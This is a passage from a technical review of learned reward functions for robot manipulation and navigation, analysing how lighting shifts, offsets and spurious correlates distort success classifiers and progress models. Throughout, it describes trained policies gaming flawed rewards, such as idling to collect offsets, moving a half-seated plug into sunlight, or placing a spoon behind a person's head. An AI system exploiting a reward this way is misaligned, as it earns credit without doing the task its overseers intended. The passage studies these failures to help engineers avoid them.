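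Ji and colleagues do not claim that goal similarity is uninformative. They prefer models that give each observation a single progress value $\Phi$, because the progress over a whole run then equals the sum of the progress over its parts, however the run is divided. But this property does not protect against changes in light. If $\Phi$ drops when a lamp goes out, the drop counts as lost progress. Ji and colleagues note that consistent sums do not guarantee a faithful measure of physical progress. They also run a test with random image noise, but none with changed lighting.

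### A classifier with a brightness term

A small made-up classifier shows what a dependence on light does to a success reward. Let $x$ be the fraction of the plug that is in the socket, from 0 to 1, and let $L$ be the deviation of the image's brightness from the training average, scaled so that −1 is a dark image and 1 a bright one. The classifier computes

$$z = 6x - 3 + 2L$$

and turns $z$ into a probability with the sigmoid function. As in PAKT, the reward is 1 if this probability exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. The term $2L$ should not be there. It could arise if the operator happened to record more of the successes around noon, so that brightness helped to separate the training images.

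The threshold of 0.85 corresponds to $z > 1.735$, which gives

$$x > 0.789 - L/3.$$

| Image brightness | Insertion at which the reward begins | Probability at half insertion | Probability at full insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, $L=-1$ | never | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Average, $L=0$ | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Bright, $L=1$ | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

In average light, the classifier already accepts a plug that is only about four fifths of the way in. In bright light, it accepts one that is less than half inserted, which is a false positive. In the dark, when $L$ is below about −0.63, even a fully inserted plug earns no reward.

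The brightness term adds the same amount to $z$ for every plug position, so it is an offset error. Within one lighting condition, a deeper plug still gets a higher score, but the offset pushes scores across the fixed threshold, which is a threshold error. Comparing scores across lighting conditions also produces an order error, in which a worse situation outranks a better one. For example, a half-inserted plug in bright light scores 0.88, while a fully inserted one in the dark scores 0.73.

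An offset in $z$ changes how much the probability rises as the insertion progresses. Going from half to full insertion raises the probability by 0.45 in average light, by 0.61 in the dark and by only 0.11 in bright light. If the robot used the probability as a graded reward, it would gain much less from finishing the insertion in bright light.

Because one unit of brightness $L$ counts as much as a third of the full insertion, the change in light from a passing cloud can outweigh the arm's movement. Suppose the arm works beside a sunny window and pushes the plug from $x=0.5$ to $x=0.8$ while a cloud takes $L$ from 1 to −1. The probability falls from 0.88 to 0.45, so a reward based on the change in score would penalise a correct movement. If the sun returns while the arm rests at $x=0.5$, the probability jumps from 0.12 to 0.88 and the reward switches from 0 to 1 without any movement.

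Automatic exposure would remove part of this change, since $L$ describes the image, not the room. In Cowling's experiment, the front camera's $L$ would have stayed close to 0 despite the 11.5-fold drop in room light. But the robot's hand can cause a similar problem. If the hand shades the socket as it approaches, and $L$ falls from 0 to −1 by the time the plug is fully in, $z$ never rises above 1 and the robot never receives a reward, even though the lamps have not changed.

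### When a constant offset matters

Suppose a change in the light adds a constant $c$ to the reward at every step. If all episodes last $T$ steps, the total rises by

$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}),$$

whatever the robot does. The best policy stays the best. Offsets can still affect training even then. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) describes how a constant shift leaves the optimal policy unchanged but alters how the robot explores. If value estimates start near zero, a positive shift makes actions that the robot has already tried look better than untried ones, and a negative shift does the opposite.

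The situation changes if the episode ends when the robot succeeds. Success is worth 1, but it also stops the flow of offsets. With $c = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, never finishing is worth

$$\frac{0.05}{1 - 0.99} = 5.$$

A robot that collects the offset for $n$ steps and then succeeds gets $5 - 4\gamma^n$, or about 2.6 for $n = 50$. This return grows with the delay but stays below 5. A time limit reduces the problem but may not remove it, since idling is still worth 3.2 with a limit of 100 steps. At this discount, any offset above 0.01 makes endless idling more valuable than immediate success.

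A modest fault can produce an offset of this size. In average light, the made-up classifier assigns a probability of 0.047 to a plug that has not entered the socket, which would make idling worth 4.7 if the probability were used as a graded reward. In bright light the probability is 0.27 and idling is worth 27, while in the dark idling is worth only 0.7. PAKT's threshold avoids the problem by setting all low scores to zero. SERL uses the logarithm of the probability, which is never positive, so idling never adds to the total.

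Negative offsets instead encourage the robot to finish quickly, which is useful if success is the only way to end an episode. But if dropping the plug also ends an episode, then with an offset of −0.05 the robot scores higher by dropping the plug at once, for a total of 0, than by taking more than 18 steps to succeed.

These effects also arise in imitation learning, without any change in the light. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines methods in which a network learns to tell an expert's actions from the robot's, and the robot is rewarded for actions that resemble the expert's. One common formula for this reward is always positive. In the paper's example, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. These two steps earn about 0.30 and 0.48, and stepping back from the second state to the first earns roughly nothing. At a discount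 of 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.77, but going back once before finishing is worth 1.06 because the robot collects the 0.30 twice.

Experiments with the same type of reward found both effects. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), robots with purely positive rewards failed to learn the task in every simulated environment, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Purely negative rewards worked well where only success ended the episode. In an environment with several possible endings, they led to shorter episodes but fewer successes. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for reward learning, isolates the effect with two tasks that differ only in the reward for each step. The best behaviour is to keep going when every step earns +1 and to stop as soon as possible when every step earns −1.

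The cause is that most software assigns a reward of zero to everything after an episode ends, so the offset raises the value of continuing but not of having finished. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore have their method also learn a reward for the time after the end. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), this kind of problem may partly explain why researchers who learn rewards from human preferences often force all episodes to the same length. ReViND guards against it more simply by making every reward before the goal negative. Its sun label can only be 0 or 1, so a mistake about the light can change the reward for a step to −0.25 or −1 but never make it positive. If the label were instead a graded score that could reach 1.4, a sunny step could have a reward of +0.05, and the robot would collect more reward by circling in the sun than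 by reaching the goal.

Progress models raise a related problem. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, show that rewarding each increase in estimated progress $\Phi$ does not lead to the intended goal once discounting comes in. The discounted total is

$$\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t\,[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t),$$

so the robot gains by staying in states with high progress. Leaving the discount aside, a robot at $\Phi = 0.9$ can gain only another 0.1 by finishing but could lose 0.9 by dropping the part, so trying pays only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. Tan and colleagues instead use $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, whose discounted sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the robot does, and add a separate reward of 1 for completion. On three real tasks, the average success rate was 85.0% with this correction and 41.3%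 without it.

The correction also limits the damage from changing light. A cloud that lowers $\Phi$ mid-run and then moves on has no effect on the total, because the intermediate values cancel. But *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the episode ends after $n$ steps, a term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ remains and can change which policy is best. The light in the final image therefore still matters.

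The completion reward has no such protection. Tan and colleagues' system declares a task complete when $\Phi$ reaches 0.95. If dim light lowered every estimate by 0.1, a finished task would score only 0.90, and the robot would never receive the reward for it. If bright light raised every estimate by 0.1, the robot would receive the reward when its true progress was only 0.85.

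## Raw sensor readings and image features as reward inputs

A learned reward function can respond only to what its input measures. An input that hardly changes with the light keeps a lamp or a cloud from affecting the reward, but it may also omit information the task depends on. The table compares five kinds of input by how much they change with the light and what task information they omit.

| Input | What it measures | Effect of light and weather | Task facts it can miss |
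|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | light at each point of the sensor, after the camera's processing | most changes in light, fog or drops on the lens alter them | forces, hidden contacts, gaps smaller than a pixel |
| Hand-written image features | one chosen property, such as a colour ratio or the difference between two images | the formula cancels some changes and lets others through | whatever the formula leaves out, such as black versus white |
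| Features from pretrained networks | patterns that were useful in the network's training | differs widely between networks | fine detail, and differences the network has learned to ignore |
| Geometry from depth or lidar | distances and shapes | room light matters little to lidar; fog, rain and direct sun cause errors | flat objects, wetness, clear ice |
| Contact and motion signals | force, touch, joint position, acceleration | none from light; weather acts through the contact itself | anything the robot has not touched |

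### Low-level does not mean fragile

A "low-level" measurement is one that has had little processing. The amount of processing does not determine how much lighting affects a measurement or a feature computed from it. Pixel values and force readings, for example, are both low-level. A pixel value falls when the light dims, unless the camera compensates, but lighting does not affect a force sensor in a robot's wrist, which measures how far a piece of metal bends under load.

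The physical quantity a reward input measures therefore matters more than how much the input is processed. The automatic exposure on Cowling's arm compensated for most of an 11.5-fold drop in room light before any network received the image. Adding a network on top of the pixels can also make the reward more sensitive to lighting, as the brightness term in the made-up classifier did.

### Gripper width and image subtraction

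In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), robots judged their own grasps using both raw sensor readings and image features. Between 6 and 14 arms made about 800,000 grasp attempts over two months, and nobody labelled the results by hand. Each arm closed its gripper and checked the position of the fingers. If they were still more than 1 cm apart, something was probably between them, and the system recorded a success. A network then learned from these labels to predict whether a planned grasp would work. In reinforcement-learning terms, the label was a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

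The lighting differed from robot to robot but did not affect the finger reading. However, the rule often missed thin objects. A notepad 5 mm thick holds the fingers only 5 mm apart, so the rule counts a good grasp as a failure. The researchers therefore added a drop test. After trying to pick something up, the arm dropped anything it was holding, and comparing images of the bin from before and after the drop showed whether the gripper had held an object.

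When image subtraction compares two images taken only seconds apart, the same lamps usually illuminate both, so the unchanged parts of the bin cancel out whether the laboratory is dark or bright. The image formula still predicts some errors. Halving the light at a fixed exposure shrinks the difference between the images by 27%, so the difference made by a small grey object on a grey floor could fall below a fixed threshold. If a cloud passes or the camera adjusts its exposure between the two images, the whole image changes, and an empty gripper could be counted as a success.

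### Colour that cancels the light

Some hand-written features try to remove the effect of light from a single image. A fixed colour threshold, like the one behind ReViND's sun labels, doesn't attempt this. Ratios between colour channels do part of the job. *A multi-sensor robotic platform for ground mapping and estimation* (2021) describes patches of ground by three angles, one for each channel. The angle for red is

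$$c_1 = \arctan\frac{R}{\max(G,B)},$$

where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the red, green and blue pixel values. Dimming all three by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged, but a change in the colour of the light does not.

Maddern, Stewart and colleagues (2014), in *Illumination Invariant Imaging*, use a formula that cancels both, under certain conditions. Let $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ be the sensor's blue, green and red responses, and let $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ be the wavelengths at which these channels are most sensitive. The illumination-invariant value is

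$$I = \log R_2 - \alpha\log R_1 - (1-\alpha)\log R_3, \qquad \frac{1}{\lambda_2} = \frac{\alpha}{\lambda_1} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\lambda_3}.$$

The formula works because the logarithm turns a product into a sum. Each channel's response becomes

$$\log R_i = \log B + \log m_i - \frac{c}{T\lambda_i}.$$

Here $B$ is the brightness of the light, adjusted for the angle at which it strikes the surface. The term $m_i$ depends on the material and the channel, $T$ is the colour temperature of the light in kelvin, and $c$ is a physical constant. The three weights in $I$ ($1$, $-\alpha$ and $-(1-\alpha)$) add up to zero, so $\log B$ cancels. The condition on $\alpha$ makes the temperature terms cancel too, so $I$ depends only on the material.

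One of the cameras Maddern and colleagues used has sensitivity peaks at 470, 540 and 620 nanometres, which gives $\alpha = 0.464$. Suppose a patch of path in sunlight at 5,500 kelvin produces responses of 0.30 in blue, 0.40 in green and 0.45 in red. In the shade, where it is lit by bluer skylight at 10,000 kelvin, the green response might fall to a fifth of its sunlit value. The model then gives responses of 0.083 in blue, 0.080 in green and 0.068 in red. The value of $I$ is 0.07 in both cases, but the angle $c_1$ falls from 48 to 39 degrees.

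The cancellation rests on these assumptions:

- Each colour channel responds to a single wavelength. Real channels cover a band, but Maddern and colleagues cite results in which the method still works for bands 60 to 100 nanometres wide.
- The light has the spectrum of a glowing hot body, known as a black body. Natural daylight comes close, with colour temperatures from about 4,000 to 25,000 kelvin.
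- One such light dominates at each point, and the surface is matt, so no mirror-like highlight covers the colour of the material.
- The sensor's response is proportional to the light, with no channel saturated or close to black.

Maddern and colleagues tested the formula by driving a car around a 670-metre loop once an hour for 24 hours and comparing images of 71 places. Between 07:00 and 20:00, the converted images of a place matched each other much better than the ordinary colour images did. At night, the ordinary images matched better. The conversion gave poor results because the light came from sodium street lamps and white LED headlamps, neither of which is a black body. The ordinary images stayed consistent because the artificial light did not change.

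Evidence on the assumptions is mixed. In *Camera Calibration for Daylight Specular-Point Locus* (2017), one camera's measurements under 86 lights fell roughly on the straight line the theory predicts, although neither the lights nor the sensor met the assumptions exactly. But *Off the Planckian Locus* (Tedla, Little and colleagues, 2025) points out that LED colours can be far from black-body colours. The theoretical value of $\alpha$ is also not always the best one. Maddern and colleagues found that about 0.49 worked best for the camera above, and *Learning Matchable Image Transformations for Long-term Metric Visual Localization* (2019) notes that in practice engineers tune the weights to the environment and the sensor. The formula therefore suits the field robot in daylight better than an arm under LED panels.

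Cancelling $B$ removes every change that affects all three channels by the same factor, including changes in the material. In theory, white, grey and black surfaces all get the same value of $I$, so a white plug cannot be distinguished from a black socket. If water darkens clay by 40% in every channel, $I$ does not change, and a cost map based only on $I$ would treat the wet clay as dry. Real water may not darken all colours equally, and Maddern and colleagues argue that one channel is enough to tell most natural materials apart. However, their tests involved locating a vehicle and classifying street scenes, where ignoring a wet road is an advantage.

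### Geometry from depth and lidar

Depth measurements avoid the black-and-white problem, because a plug that sticks out of its socket has a different shape from one that is fully seated, whatever its colour. Their robustness to changes in light depends on the sensor. Lidar supplies its own light, so a ceiling lamp makes little difference, although rain, fog and low sun cause the errors described earlier. A stereo camera calculates depth by matching points between two ordinary images, so it needs enough light and visible texture. Many other depth cameras project an infrared pattern, which bright sunlight can wash out.

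Depth cameras also miss objects that have almost no height. The 2016 grasping study compared its network, which used colour images, with a hand-engineered system that used depth images from a camera about a metre above the table. Each system emptied a bin of objects in four trials. The depth system's failure rate was 32.5% over the first 10 attempts of each trial but 50.8% over the first 30, because the objects left at the end were too small and flat for the depth camera to resolve. The network's rates were 10.0% and 17.5%. These figures describe the choice of grasps, but a reward function that checked the bin with the same depth camera would miss the same objects.

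The field robot can infer little about grip from the shape of the ground. A film of ice follows the surface of the path, and clay can become slippery without changing height. When snow smooths over a kerb, the measured shape is itself misleading, because it is the shape of the snow rather than of the ground that will support the wheels.

### Joint motion, images and false successes

Contact and motion signals cover only what the robot has already touched. Accelerometer readings can be used to rate the ground the wheels have crossed, but not the ground ahead. An arm's joint sensors record where the hand went and how fast, which is enough to judge some tasks but not others.

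In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) used a simulator to study failures that a robot reports as successes. A two-armed robot either passed a cube from one gripper to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. A script controlled the arms, and small random changes to the object's position, angle and friction made some attempts fail. A simple check based on joint data decided whether the robot reported success. Bedi kept only the episodes that passed this check, 500 for each task. The simulator's record of where the object ended up showed that 238 of the cube episodes and 159 of the peg episodes had failed. If the check had been the reward function, it would have rewarded these failures.

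Bedi then trained two detectors to find the false successes. One used 39 statistics on the speed of the arms' joints. The other used the object's horizontal position, vertical position and pixel area in the final camera image. A colour threshold located the object. The test set held 150 episodes per task.

| Task | Detector input | False successes caught | True successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
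| Cube transfer | joint motion | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Cube transfer | image | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Peg insertion | joint motion | 64.6% | 81.4% |
| Peg insertion | image | 93.8% | 99.0% |

A failed cube transfer changes the load on the arm and so changes the joint motion. A peg that ends up beside the socket affects the joint motion less. For peg insertion, the joint detector missed about a third of the false successes and rejected nearly a fifth of the true ones. Adding force data made no measurable difference.

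Bedi considers the joint figures too optimistic. In the first 100 time steps of the cube task, the speed feature averaged 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones. Because the simulator has no sensor noise, even this gap is about one standard deviation, which separates the groups fairly well. Noise that added a spread of 0.01 to the feature would shrink the gap to about a tenth of a standard deviation. In the peg task, the script also steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's motion partly revealed how far the peg had been moved.

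The image figures look better than they should for a different reason, which is that the simulator kept the lighting constant in every frame. Constant light is ideal for a colour threshold. Under a warmer lamp, the object's colour could fall outside the accepted range, and its measured area would drop to zero. The study is good evidence that the final image contains information about the peg that joint motion lacks, but it provides no evidence on how well a detector could extract that information when clouds change the light.

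### How much pretrained networks differ

Most current reward models use features from networks pretrained on large collections of images or video. *The Right Future for Action* (Gu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much the choice of network can matter. It compares V-JEPA2, which learns by predicting the features of video; DINOv2, which learns to tell images apart by their content; and VGGT, which learns the geometry of a scene.

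Gu and colleagues tested policies for a simulated robot arm. In each policy, all visual information passed through a compact internal state of 32 vectors. During training, the policy used this state to predict the features that one of the three networks, acting as a teacher, would produce a moment later. The finished policy ran without the teacher. They then re-rendered the same simulated situation with different lighting or a different table texture and measured how far the internal state moved. They divided this distance by the average distance between the states of different scenes.

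With V-JEPA2 as the teacher, the state moved least under both changes, and also under five kinds of image corruption such as blur. Success rates followed the same order at the top:

| Teacher | Original test scenes | Changed light | Changed background |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA2 | 99.2% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| DINOv2 | 98.2% | 88.2% | 44.3% |
| VGGT | 88.8% | 51.7% | 23.4% |
| None | 91.9% | 51.5% | 34.7% |

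The first two policies perform almost equally in the original scenes but very differently when the background changes, so testing only in the original scenes would have missed the difference. Under changed light, the VGGT policy did no better than the one without a teacher, which suggests that geometric features are not always robust to lighting. VGGT infers geometry from ordinary colour images, unlike lidar, which measures distance directly. However, the VGGT policy was also the weakest in the original scenes, so lighting cannot be the only cause.

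This evidence about rewards is indirect, because the distances describe the internal states of trained policies, not the teachers' own features, and no reward function was involved. Gu and colleagues also report the link between a steady state and a high success rate as an association and do not claim that one causes the other. All their experiments were in simulation.

Measuring feature stability against the average distance between different scenes can also mislead, because that distance is large compared with many differences that a reward must detect. Suppose a new lamp moves a feature vector by 5% of that distance, and a memory module that is not fully inserted and sticks out by half a millimetre moves it by 1%. The features would look very stable, yet the lamp would have five times the effect of the failed insertion.

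### Raw and processed CLIP rewards

The simplest reward from a pretrained network compares an image with an instruction. CLIP turns each into a vector, called an embedding, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) plotted this raw reward over a run in which a simulated arm pressed a button correctly. The reward fluctuated strongly and often fell as the arm approached the button. They also embedded images of five tasks from three camera positions. The embeddings grouped by camera position rather than by task, so an irrelevant difference between images affected them more than what the robot was doing.

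MARVL processes the raw reward in three steps. In the first, Zhou and colleagues fine-tune CLIP on 500 images of simulated scenes from different viewpoints. Two encoders learn to separate scene content from camera position, and the reward uses only the scene content.

The second step divides the task into stages and keeps mainly the part of each embedding that relates to progress. For each stage, subtracting the embedding of a start image from that of a goal image gives a direction $d$. The method splits the change in embedding since the start into a part along $d$ and a remainder perpendicular to it. It keeps the part along $d$ and multiplies the remainder by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is now a setting between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the remainder shrinks to a tenth, and the ratio of signal energy to noise energy rises by a factor of 100.

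Finally, a soft threshold suppresses low scores. The system sets the threshold at a chosen quantile of the scores from the first 10,000 training steps, so that ordinary background similarity produces almost no reward.

During correct runs, the projected reward rose steadily, while the raw reward fluctuated. Zhou and colleagues also switched the camera position at random every five steps. The raw reward jumped with each switch, while the reward from the fine-tuned scene encoder stayed consistent. On eight simulated tasks with five random seeds each, agents trained with MARVL learned faster and succeeded more often than those trained with earlier CLIP-based rewards. MARVL matched the simulator's hand-written reward on tasks such as closing a window and did better on pushing and door opening.

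The policies in these experiments received the simulator's state instead of images. Changing the picture could therefore affect them only through the reward, which makes this a cleaner test of a reward function than most. But Zhou and colleagues changed the viewpoint, not the light, and the projection does not guarantee the same protection against a new lamp. If the lamp shifts the embedding by a vector $\ell$, the measured progress changes by

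$$\frac{\ell\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}.$$

This is zero only if the lamp's effect is at right angles to $d$. If someone took the start image in the morning and the goal image in the evening, $d$ includes the change in daylight, and a sunset registers as progress. The threshold has a similar weakness, because it depends on the lighting during the first 10,000 steps.

### Rewarding DINO and its confidence

*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) leaves the pretrained network DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, unchanged and trains a small reward network on top of it. The inputs are two 512-by-512-pixel images, one from a camera on the gripper, and a written instruction. DINOv3 divides each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch with 384 numbers. The reward network compresses these to four numbers per patch, combines them with the instruction and outputs a score $s$.

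The training data came from simulated tasks that already had a hand-written reward. Krack and colleagues did not train the model to reproduce the values of that reward, only to rank pairs of situations in the right order. For a pair with scores $s_0$ and $s_1$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y(s_0-s_1)/\tau}\right),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the first situation has the higher true reward and −1 if the second does. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference between the scores.

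On new simulated runs, the model correctly ranked more than 80% of pairs whose true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell for larger differences, even though these should be easier to rank. Krack and colleagues attribute this to situations that look alike but have very different rewards. For example, the model cannot identify the exact frame in which an object slips out of the gripper.

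The difference between two scores also gives a confidence,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_0-s_1)/\tau}},$$

which is the estimated probability that the first situation is better. After adjusting $\tau$ on part of the evaluation data, Krack and colleagues found that these probabilities were off by 4.3 percentage points on average. A more flexible adjustment reduced the error to 0.1 points. When the adjusted model is 90% sure of a ranking in these simulated scenes, it is right about 90% of the time.

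This confidence is easy to over-interpret because it reflects only which of two images ranks higher, not whether either image resembles the training data. Suppose that $\tau = 1$ and that afternoon sun raises an image's score by 2. If two situations are equally good, one in the sun and one under the lamp, the probability that the sunny one is better should be 0.5, but the model would assign it 0.88. The small calibration errors therefore hold for conditions like those of the evaluation data, and a changed lamp could make them larger without lowering the model's confidence.

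Krack and colleagues also trained the model on a simulated cube-lifting task and applied it to a real arm doing the same task. The reward curves looked plausible, but the real set-up had no true reward to compare them with, and the experiment did not vary the light. They also tested the model in simulation on closing a drawer after training it only on opening one. The share of correctly ranked pairs fell from 0.93 to 0.51, roughly the level of guessing. Much of the drop comes from random runs, in which the hand-written reward is almost always zero while the model still predicts gradual progress. The model's rankings were more accurate on expert runs.

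### What invariance can erase

The V-JEPA2 results suggest that some pretrained features considerably reduce the influence of light, and MARVL shows that further processing can suppress other irrelevant changes. But even a good pretrained network can fail to separate conditions that need different rewards, just as a camera image can fail to separate wet tarmac from icy tarmac. If the network gives wet clay and dry clay the same features, no reward computed from those features alone can be right for both. Training the layers on top for longer cannot recover the difference while the pretrained network stays frozen.

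A common way to make features insensitive to light is to train a network to give the same output for brightened, darkened and recoloured copies of a photograph. Wet clay looks much like a darkened copy of dry clay, so this training pushes the network to discard darkening, one of the main visible signs of water. The features may still capture other signs, such as reflections of the sky in a puddle. How much information about water they retain depends on the network, and none of the studies above measured this.

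A small gap may span only a few pixels, or less than one. Suppose a wrist camera's image covers a width of 10 cm. At PAKT's image width of 128 pixels, each pixel spans 0.78 mm, so a 0.5 mm gap is narrower than one pixel. At 512 pixels, the gap spans two or three pixels, and Rewarding DINO summarises each 16-pixel-wide patch in four numbers. The gap may still affect those numbers, but the reward network has to distinguish its effect from those of shadows and highlights in the same patch.

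A test that checks only whether the score stays the same can miss this kind of loss. *RARM* (2026) tested its progress model for robot manipulation on edited frames from one successful run. The edits added glare, a green tint, a black box over part of the image, or a distortion that imitates a misaligned camera. The model estimated progress by comparing the edited run with an unedited demonstration. In every case the estimate stayed close to a straight line from start to finish, which the paper takes as evidence of robustness. But a model that only counted frames would also produce a straight line. Testing a failed run with the same glare would show whether the model can still detect failure.

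An engineer can sometimes recover the missing fact from another sensor. On PAKT's arm, the position of the hand can reveal that a firmly held module is half a millimetre too high, regardless of the lighting. The field robot has no equally early signal for wet clay. It can detect the loss of grip through its wheels only after it has driven onto the clay, when the planner has already chosen the route.

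## How reward errors affect what the robot learns

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy according to the rewards it earns, so errors in the reward can cause errors in behaviour. If the reward function misses a success, such as a correctly seated plug, the robot has nothing to learn from. The robot learns to leave plugs half seated if it gets a reward for a false success, such as a half-seated plug.

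### Missed successes and false successes

Suppose the reward is 1 when a success classifier accepts an attempt and 0 otherwise. The classifier misses a fraction $m$ of the real successes and accepts a fraction $f$ of the failures. A policy that succeeds with probability $p$ then earns an average reward of

$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f = f + p\,(1-m-f).$$

If $m+f$ is below 1, a policy that succeeds more often still receives more reward on average. Errors at fixed rates therefore don't change which policy is best, but they weaken the training signal. Suppose an untrained arm seats the plug in 5% of attempts and the classifier never accepts a failure. With no misses, the first reward comes after 20 attempts on average. If dim light makes the classifier miss 80% of the successes, the average rises to 100. The hypothetical classifier with the brightness term missed every success in the dark, so training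 there could never start.

Missed successes can also change how the robot does the task. If the hand shades the socket when approaching from the window side, and the classifier misses those successes, the policy will learn to approach from the other side. This still gets the plug into the socket, but it may be slower.

False positives are more dangerous than false negatives because the robot can learn to cause them more often. Suppose sunlight falls on the socket from one side, and the classifier accepts 90% of half-inserted plugs held in the sun. A policy that seats 60% of the plugs earns an average reward of 0.48 per attempt if the classifier misses a fifth of its successes. A policy that pushes the plug halfway in and stops in the sun earns 0.90. At first the arm does this only by chance, but each reward makes the policy more likely to do it again. The share of false positives grows during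 training even though the classifier stays the same.

*Robometer* includes a count of such errors on a real arm. The robot had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The starting point was π0, a general-purpose policy that succeeded in 20% of attempts. The reward model scored each step and decided when the task was done. Each step before that received a penalty of 1 minus the predicted progress, which ranged from 0 to 1. A false success therefore brought a high reward and ended the penalties.

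The experiment compared Robometer's reward model with RoboReward, an earlier model that scores videos from 1 to 5. During training, RoboReward produced 51 success signals, 45 of them false. It often gave the top score when the arm moved an object other than the bowl. Robometer produced 18 success signals, all correct. After about 40 minutes of training, the policy succeeded in 85% of 20 test attempts with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. Despite the false signals, the policy trained with RoboReward did better than at the start, perhaps because it also received rewards for real successes.

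In a longer task, the arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. π0 tended to drop the corn next to the pot. RoboReward often gave these failed attempts the top grade, and the system moved on to the lid. With RoboReward, the success rate stayed at 20%, compared with 70% with Robometer. The policy trained with RoboReward often dropped the corn into other parts of the dish rack.

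### Average error and regret

*Regret* is the amount of true reward that a robot loses because it trained on the learned reward instead of the correct one. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total that policy $\pi$ earns under the correct reward, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the total under the learned reward. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the correct reward and $\hat\pi$ the best for the learned one, the regret is

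$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = [J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)] + [\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)] + [\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the learned reward. If the learned reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct one in every situation, the other two brackets are each at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The regret is then at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or about $67\varepsilon$ at PAKT's discount of 0.97.

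This guarantee requires a small error everywhere, but a test set measures only the average error over recorded images. An average error of 0.01 can come from an error of 1 on 1% of the images. If those images show a situation in which $\hat\pi$ spends all its time, the last bracket is about 33 instead of 0.33. Training makes this likely, because maximising the learned reward favours situations where that reward is too high. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots trained on visual reward models, cites *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) for the general point that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation.

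### Rewards that follow a correlate of success

Many learned rewards come from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two runs. The usual model assumes that run $B$ wins against run $A$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}},$$

where $r$ is the total reward of a run, and training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this method on three simulated robot tasks. They fitted each reward to 52,326 comparisons and took the choices from the task's true reward, so the labels contained no human error. They then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true one.

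| Task | Test comparisons ranked correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The fault lay in the learned reward, not in the search for a policy. On the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 124. Under the true reward, the same two policies scored −27 and 129.

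In nearly all the recorded feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The signed difference between their positions therefore shrank along with the distance. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, so a spoon behind the person's head scores higher than one in the mouth. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly more common in states with high reward, and the trained arm folded up and spun. The learned reward had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but the recordings contained nothing like the spinning.

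Tien and colleagues then removed inputs that the true reward does not use, such as joint angles and speeds. On the reaching task, performance rose almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing such inputs did not help on the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward needs. They also penalised the policy for leaving the range of the training data, but performance got even worse.

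These rewards used the simulator's record of positions, speeds and forces instead of camera images, so lighting did not affect them. In a reward that uses images, brightness could cause the same kind of error as joint speed did here.

### An illustration: successes by day, failures by lamplight

Suppose an operator records all the seated plugs in daylight and all the unseated ones after dark. Let $u$ be 1 for a seated plug and −1 for an unseated one, and let $L$ be 1 in daylight and −1 after dark. A classifier that mixes the two facts computes

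$$z = 4\,[(1-w)\,u + w\,L],$$

where $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the light. In these recordings $u$ and $L$ are always equal, so $z$ is 4 for every success and −4 for every failure, whatever the value of $w$. A classifier that looks only at the plug and one that looks only at the light have the same training error. They also have the same test error if the test images come from the same sessions.

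With $w = 0.75$, an unseated plug in daylight gets $z = 2$ and a probability of 0.88, which exceeds PAKT's threshold of 0.85. A seated plug after dark gets $z = -2$ and a probability of 0.12. If the arm trains by day, every attempt earns the reward, so the reward provides no signal for improving the policy. If it trains after dark, no attempt earns the reward. A bench with one sunny corner is worse, because the arm can then collect the reward by moving the plug into the sunlight without learning the task, even though the test error is zero.

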